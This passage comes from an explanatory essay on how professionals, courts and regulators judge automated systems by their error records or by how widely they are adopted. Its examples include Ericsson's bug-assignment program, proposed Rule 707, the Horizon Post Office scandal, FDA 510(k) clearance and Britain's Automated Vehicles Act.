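Reputation also worked against the system. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that it did not work, but the crashes blamed on it all involved aircraft that did not have it installed. Some pilots also believed they had flown with the system when they had used a different one, possibly because several military systems had similar names. Confirming which system a professional has used is therefore worthwhile before giving weight to their experience.

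Three of the 15 pilots thought the system would change how pilots fly, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower with it. If pilots fly closer to the ground because they have the system, it will face harder recoveries than it did in testing, and the record that led the pilots to trust it could become a less reliable guide.

The study took place before the system entered regular service, and the pilots had helped to develop it. Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made the pilots' views too positive. Pilots outside the project might have relied more on gossip, since they had no test flights of their own to judge by.

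### Bug reports at Ericsson

Engineers at the telecommunications company Ericsson used a detailed record to decide how much to rely on a program that reads software bug reports and sends each one to the part of the organisation most likely to fix the bug. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, based on interviews with nine people and a study of the company's records. Two of the interviewees had developed the program and later co-authored the paper.

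In 2017 the program only added its recommendations to the reports, which people continued to assign. After about a year, Ericsson found that people had chosen correctly 75–78% of the time and the program about 50%. A manager said the company would end the project unless the program reached 70% by November 2018. The developers got it to about 65%, and Ericsson put the project on hold.

They revived it by making a smaller claim. The program gave each prediction a confidence score, and its confident predictions were right more often. It also did particularly well for one module, a large section of the product with its own teams. From April 2019 the program assigned reports to that module and two others only when its confidence was above a set threshold, and people handled the rest.

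By early 2022 the program was assigning about 30% of all reports, with 75% accuracy. That figure is as high as the one for the people it replaced, but the comparison favors the program. The human figure covered every report, while the program's covered only those it assigned with high confidence, which people may also find easier. The measure may understate accuracy for both people and the program, because it counted an assignment as correct only if the first module assigned also fixed the bug, and some bugs need one team to investigate and another to fix them.

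People working on different modules disagreed about how good the program had to be. Many insisted on a confidence score of 98% or 99% before it could send them a report. One manager was happy with 50%, because most reports started with her module anyway. A maintenance leader in a module closer to the hardware wanted at least 85% accuracy, since a report sent to his teams by mistake was hard to reassign.

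The costs help to explain the disagreement. Ericsson estimated that assigning a report by hand took three senior engineers two minutes each, or six minutes of work in total. One manager put the cost of a wrong assignment at five to ten hours. If it is five hours, a program that is wrong two percentage points more often than people loses

0.02 × 5 hours = 6 minutes

per report, which cancels the whole saving. The engineers who save the six minutes are also different from those who lose the five hours. One module's satisfaction with the program is therefore a poor guide to whether another should use it.

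Adoption still grew quickly. By the end of 2019 the program was assigning reports across all the modules for Ericsson's 4G and 5G products, including the one with the sceptical maintenance leader. The developers thought exempting that module would set a bad example for the others. Refusing the exemption may have been good management, but once modules could not refuse the program, the number using it was no longer evidence that it worked.

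Some people hardly noticed that they had adopted an automated system. More than two years after a program began assigning bug reports itself, one of the senior engineers who coordinated the reports believed it was still only making recommendations. Counting him in a survey as a satisfied user of automatic assignment would have provided no evidence of how well it worked.

### A choice that none of the studies offered

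Doctors, pilots and engineers all wanted to see a system work under their own conditions, preferably while people still did the job in the usual way. The Singapore clinic, for example, kept its radiologists, and Ericsson kept its human coordinators. Colleagues and institutions had more influence before people had used a system than afterwards, at least in the accounts from Singapore, the two European hospitals and the test pilots. The War College experiment can't confirm this pattern, because its officers never used the technology they rated.

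None of these studies made professionals choose between a better record and wider adoption. Researchers could test that choice by adapting the fairer version of the maze experiment, which varies accuracy and adoption separately. They could offer radiologists two programs with the same price and speed. The first has missed 5 of 100 cancers in a local trial, and three other hospitals use it. The second has no published trial, but 300 hospitals use it.

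The radiologists' choices might differ from what professionals say in interviews. Doctors know they are supposed to care about evidence, so some may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they bought a program because everyone else had it. A choice experiment would not remove that pressure completely, but it could reveal a preference for popular systems that few doctors would admit to or perhaps have even noticed.

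## Which evidence courts and regulators accept

Courts and regulators usually have to give reasons for accepting evidence. Depending on the legal rule, they consider how often a method or machine is wrong or whether people already accept it. The balance between the two varies a great deal between areas of law.

### General acceptance and error rates

In 1923 an appeal court in Washington, D.C., upheld a trial judge's refusal to let a jury hear evidence from an early lie detector. James Frye, on trial for murder, had taken a test that looked for lies in changes of blood pressure, and the psychologist who ran it was ready to testify that Frye was telling the truth. The court held in *Frye v. United States* that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before evidence based on it can be admitted, and that this test had not.

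A judge using *Frye* counts how many experts accept a method, so Goldman's warning about experts who learn from one another applies. The count also depends on which experts the judge includes. For example, most professional lie-detector examiners presumably accept lie detectors.

Forensic examiners accepted microscopic hair comparison for decades, and American courts admitted it. In 2002 Houck and Budowle compared examiners' conclusions with DNA tests. In 80 cases, the examiners had concluded that a hair could have come from a particular person, and DNA ruled that person out in nine (11%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. Examiners could not have learned this rate from their agreement with one another, because before DNA testing they rarely had a separate answer to check against.

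The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their sons' birth defects. Lower courts had excluded their experts' evidence, partly because it relied on reanalyses of earlier studies that were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether a method is reliable. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and what standards control its use. General acceptance is still on the list but no longer decides the matter. (The families lost anyway, when the appeal court excluded the evidence again under the new test.)

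Under *Daubert*, a judge can admit a new program that has tested well before experts in the field generally accept it, and can exclude a popular program that nobody has tested. Several states, including New York and Illinois, still apply *Frye*, which requires general acceptance, so a federal court could admit a program that a nearby state court excludes.

### Machine output without an expert

These tests apply to expert witnesses, and the federal version is now in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. But non-expert witnesses can also report a machine's conclusions. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

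The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to cover machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Such output would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony, even when no expert presents it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of a malpractice case in which a party offers an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

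An early draft exempted "the output of basic scientific instruments or routinely relied upon commercial software". Under that wording, a party could have relied on a program's wide use instead of showing that it worked. According to Bexis (2025), who blogs about drug and device law, some of the committee's advisers thought the exemption was too broad. The version published for comment exempted only "simple scientific instruments" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025).

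Many commenters still found the narrower exemption in proposed Rule 707 vague or unnecessary, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Even a simple instrument can be wrong, as when a thermometer reads three degrees too high. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, objected in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* that geolocation data can be imprecise even though people use it routinely.

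In May 2026 the committee revised the rule again but decided not to advance it. The new draft (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) covers artificial intelligence rather than all machine output and drops the exemption for instruments. It exempts only facts that a judge may accept without proof because they are generally known or easy to confirm from sources nobody could reasonably question. A program's popularity could still matter if a judge assumes that a well-known program is also generally known to be accurate.

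The revised rule would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". The factors listed in the draft's explanatory note also include whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it, but not the number of users.

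Whether a system was tested in circumstances similar to those of its use can matter more than its error rate. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. That is a low rate for a border officer comparing one traveller with one passport. If the police compare a robber's photograph with a database of a million faces, the program will produce about ten false matches, so a match on its own is weak evidence against anyone.

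Under the note, a court should usually exclude a system's output if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The party offering the output can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and present validation studies that show few errors. The committee's position is close to computational reliabilism, because a good record can make up for opacity if someone is in court to answer questions about that record.

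Critics disagreed about whether courts need the rule. Some thought there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the first version. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", Law360 reports.

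Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by an AI. The rule generally bars witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them, and courts would use its existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

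Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled an October symposium to ask, among other things, whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

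### England's presumption that computers work

Before 2000, English courts could admit computer evidence only if the computer had been operating properly (Harris, 2025). This requirement came from section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Parliament repealed it in 1999, partly because the Post Office wanted to make its prosecutions easier, according to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*.

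The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended the repeal. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. After the repeal, courts applied an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

Judges had developed that presumption for devices such as traffic lights and speedometers. It makes sense for traffic lights because thousands of drivers pass them every day and would soon notice if every direction had a green light, so a lack of complaints is some evidence that the lights work. But an accounting program can fail without anyone noticing, since a false shortfall looks the same as missing money.

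### Horizon

The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded that they make it up, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, for stealing about £75,000. The prosecution told the jury that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was robust and that she would have noticed a real computer problem. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

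Days before Seema Misra's trial, a Post Office lawyer received a memo about a Horizon fault that affected dozens of branches. The fault could make a branch's accounts appear to balance while the Post Office's own system still showed a loss or gain. The memo warned that the fault might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, but the Post Office did not disclose the memo to Misra's lawyers. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

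In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for it had omitted faults he knew about in the Horizon system from his statements. The people already convicted did not learn of the advice until 2020. The Post Office also defended Horizon publicly in 2013, pointing out that about 68,000 people in more than 11,500 branches used it to process six million transactions a day.

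Those numbers measure adoption and exposure, not failures. If one transaction in 10 million created a false shortfall, Horizon would be right 99.99999% of the time and still produce about 219 false shortfalls a year. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of Horizon cases at over 900. That averages fewer than 60 a year over about 16 years. A very low failure rate could therefore have produced more than enough false shortfalls to account for every case.

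A jury needed to know how often unexplained shortfalls came from the software rather than from theft or a mistake at the counter. A record of billions of correct transactions could not show this, because the prosecutions came from the few branches where something had gone wrong.

A defendant could challenge the presumption. EWI, a body for expert witnesses, explains that if someone shows the software may have malfunctioned, whoever relies on its output must prove that it worked. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. A peer argued in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that flaws can be "very difficult for a lone defendant, or even a group of defendants, to detect". Helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems, so the system's apparent success elsewhere became a reason to doubt the subpostmasters.

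More than 500 subpostmasters eventually sued together. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon "was not remotely robust" and that faults in the system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes imprisonment, bankruptcy, homelessness and suicides among the victims, and a slow struggle for compensation. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), reviews of about 100 further prosecutions by the benefits department were still delayed in July.

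### Reforming the presumption

Bringing back section 69 might not prevent another Horizon. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective could give evidence that a shop's tills were working properly, although she was not a computer expert. The Post Office could probably have found a manager or engineer to say the same about Horizon. A better rule would make the party relying on a program disclose its known faults and let the other side examine the error logs.

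The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption between January and April. The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates but not evidence that a device merely records. That distinction would be hard to apply to Horizon, which both recorded transactions and calculated the shortfalls.

In early 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE and several peers, supported by the opposition Conservatives, tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to require some proof that computer evidence was reliable. The legal presumption that such evidence is reliable stayed in place, which one peer called an "absurdity" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at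 change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

### Common practice and negligence

Adoption also matters when a court decides whether someone was careless. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time.

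In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, although most operators did not supply them. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Courts therefore treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof.

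The same reasoning applies to a precaution that everyone skips when they buy software. In a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand suggested that people should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a silent trial of the X-ray program would cost the hospital $50,000. Without the trial, there is a 5% chance that a fault the trial would have caught will cause $2 million of harm. The expected loss is $100,000, so a careful hospital would run the trial even if the other 300 hospitals hadn't. Courts rarely do the sum explicitly, partly because they seldom know P, but it uses a failure probability and has no place for the number of users.

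American courts long made an exception for medicine. They let doctors defend themselves by showing that they had followed their profession's usual practice, because judges and juries felt unable to second-guess it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State rejected this defence and held two eye specialists negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, even though specialists did not routinely test people under 40. Few other courts followed, but many states have since made the shift away from custom that Tacconelli and colleagues describe, while keeping usual practice as part of the evidence.

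In English law, doctors are not negligent under *Bolam* (1957) if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), courts have been able to reject that opinion if it doesn't stand up to logical analysis, for example because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits.

Where courts give custom this much weight, wide use can protect a doctor without showing that a tool works. If a patient had died after a doctor relied on Epic's original sepsis model and it gave no alert, other doctors could truthfully have testified that hundreds of hospitals used the model. Their testimony would have been the same whether the model missed 10% of cases or the 67% it missed at Michigan. The Singapore doctor who thought wide use might help in court was probably right, though the defence would be weaker once a published study had shown how often the tool failed.

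Such protection has a fair justification. Negligence depends on whether the doctor behaved reasonably, and an individual doctor often can't test a program the hospital has installed.

### Similarity to an older device

The FDA has two main routes to market for medical devices. One of them, premarket approval, is for the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves. The manufacturer must provide direct evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

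The other route, 510(k) clearance, requires the manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective and does not raise different questions of safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

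About 97% of AI devices have taken the 510(k) route. Most of the rest used De Novo, a route for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and only a handful went through premarket approval. But patients in the survey by Bracic and colleagues who preferred an AI with "FDA approval" may have imagined something closer to premarket approval.

Similarity to an older device can be good evidence if that device has a good record. A "proven in use" claim requires documented past operation, but the 510(k) route doesn't require anyone to have counted the failures of the older device, called the predicate. The predicate may even have been recalled, provided the FDA or a court did not force it off the market. Being on sale is therefore a little like being widely adopted, since it shows that others accepted the device but not necessarily how well it works.

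Small differences can also add up. Suppose the first program of its type misses 10% of cancers, and each later one misses one percentage point more than its predicate. The FDA might reasonably accept each program as equivalent to its predicate, but the tenth successor would miss 20%. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced these chains for AI devices and found that more than a third led back to devices that did not use AI.

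The FDA can ask for clinical evidence in a 510(k) submission, and some predicates have strong evidence behind them. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, through the De Novo route. Its developer had run a prospective trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the program caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of people without the disease. A later program that uses IDx-DR as its predicate has those accuracy figures to match.

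A full trial for every update to a low-risk tool would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense for the FDA to rely to some extent on similarity to devices it has already cleared. But AI devices with no reported clinical validation are recalled at a higher rate, which suggests that the FDA sometimes relies on similarity too much. A hospital should therefore find out what evidence supported a clearance before treating the clearance as a reason to trust the program.

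### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a performance standard. To pass its self-driving test, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally while nobody watches the road. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Under the Act, use in other countries does not count as proof that a car meets the standard.

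A careful human driver is a stricter benchmark than the average human driver used in the American studies of Waymo, but that benchmark is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover.

About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, where vehicles cover about 335 billion miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 630 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it was no worse than this average. That is more than twice Kalra and Paddock's figure for the United States. If careful and competent drivers have half the average death rate, the fleet would need about 1.3 billion miles without a death to show that it was no worse than them.

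No company could supply that record before its first car went on sale in Britain. The Department for Transport appears to be planning to ask instead for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and road trials. Regulators would also examine how the company manages safety and monitor the cars after release. The department is still working out the details and has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with limited commercial pilots before then. Each authorisation will specify where and in what circumstances a car may drive itself, so a company with a long American record would still need to show that the record applies to British roads.

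The Act makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need, and a more serious crime if someone then dies or is seriously injured. A duty to disclose is not enough on its own. As a prosecutor in England, the Post Office already had to give defendants any evidence that might help their case, and for years it failed to do so. The new regulators will also be able to demand documents and interview staff, and the government must monitor how the cars perform and publish a report every year.
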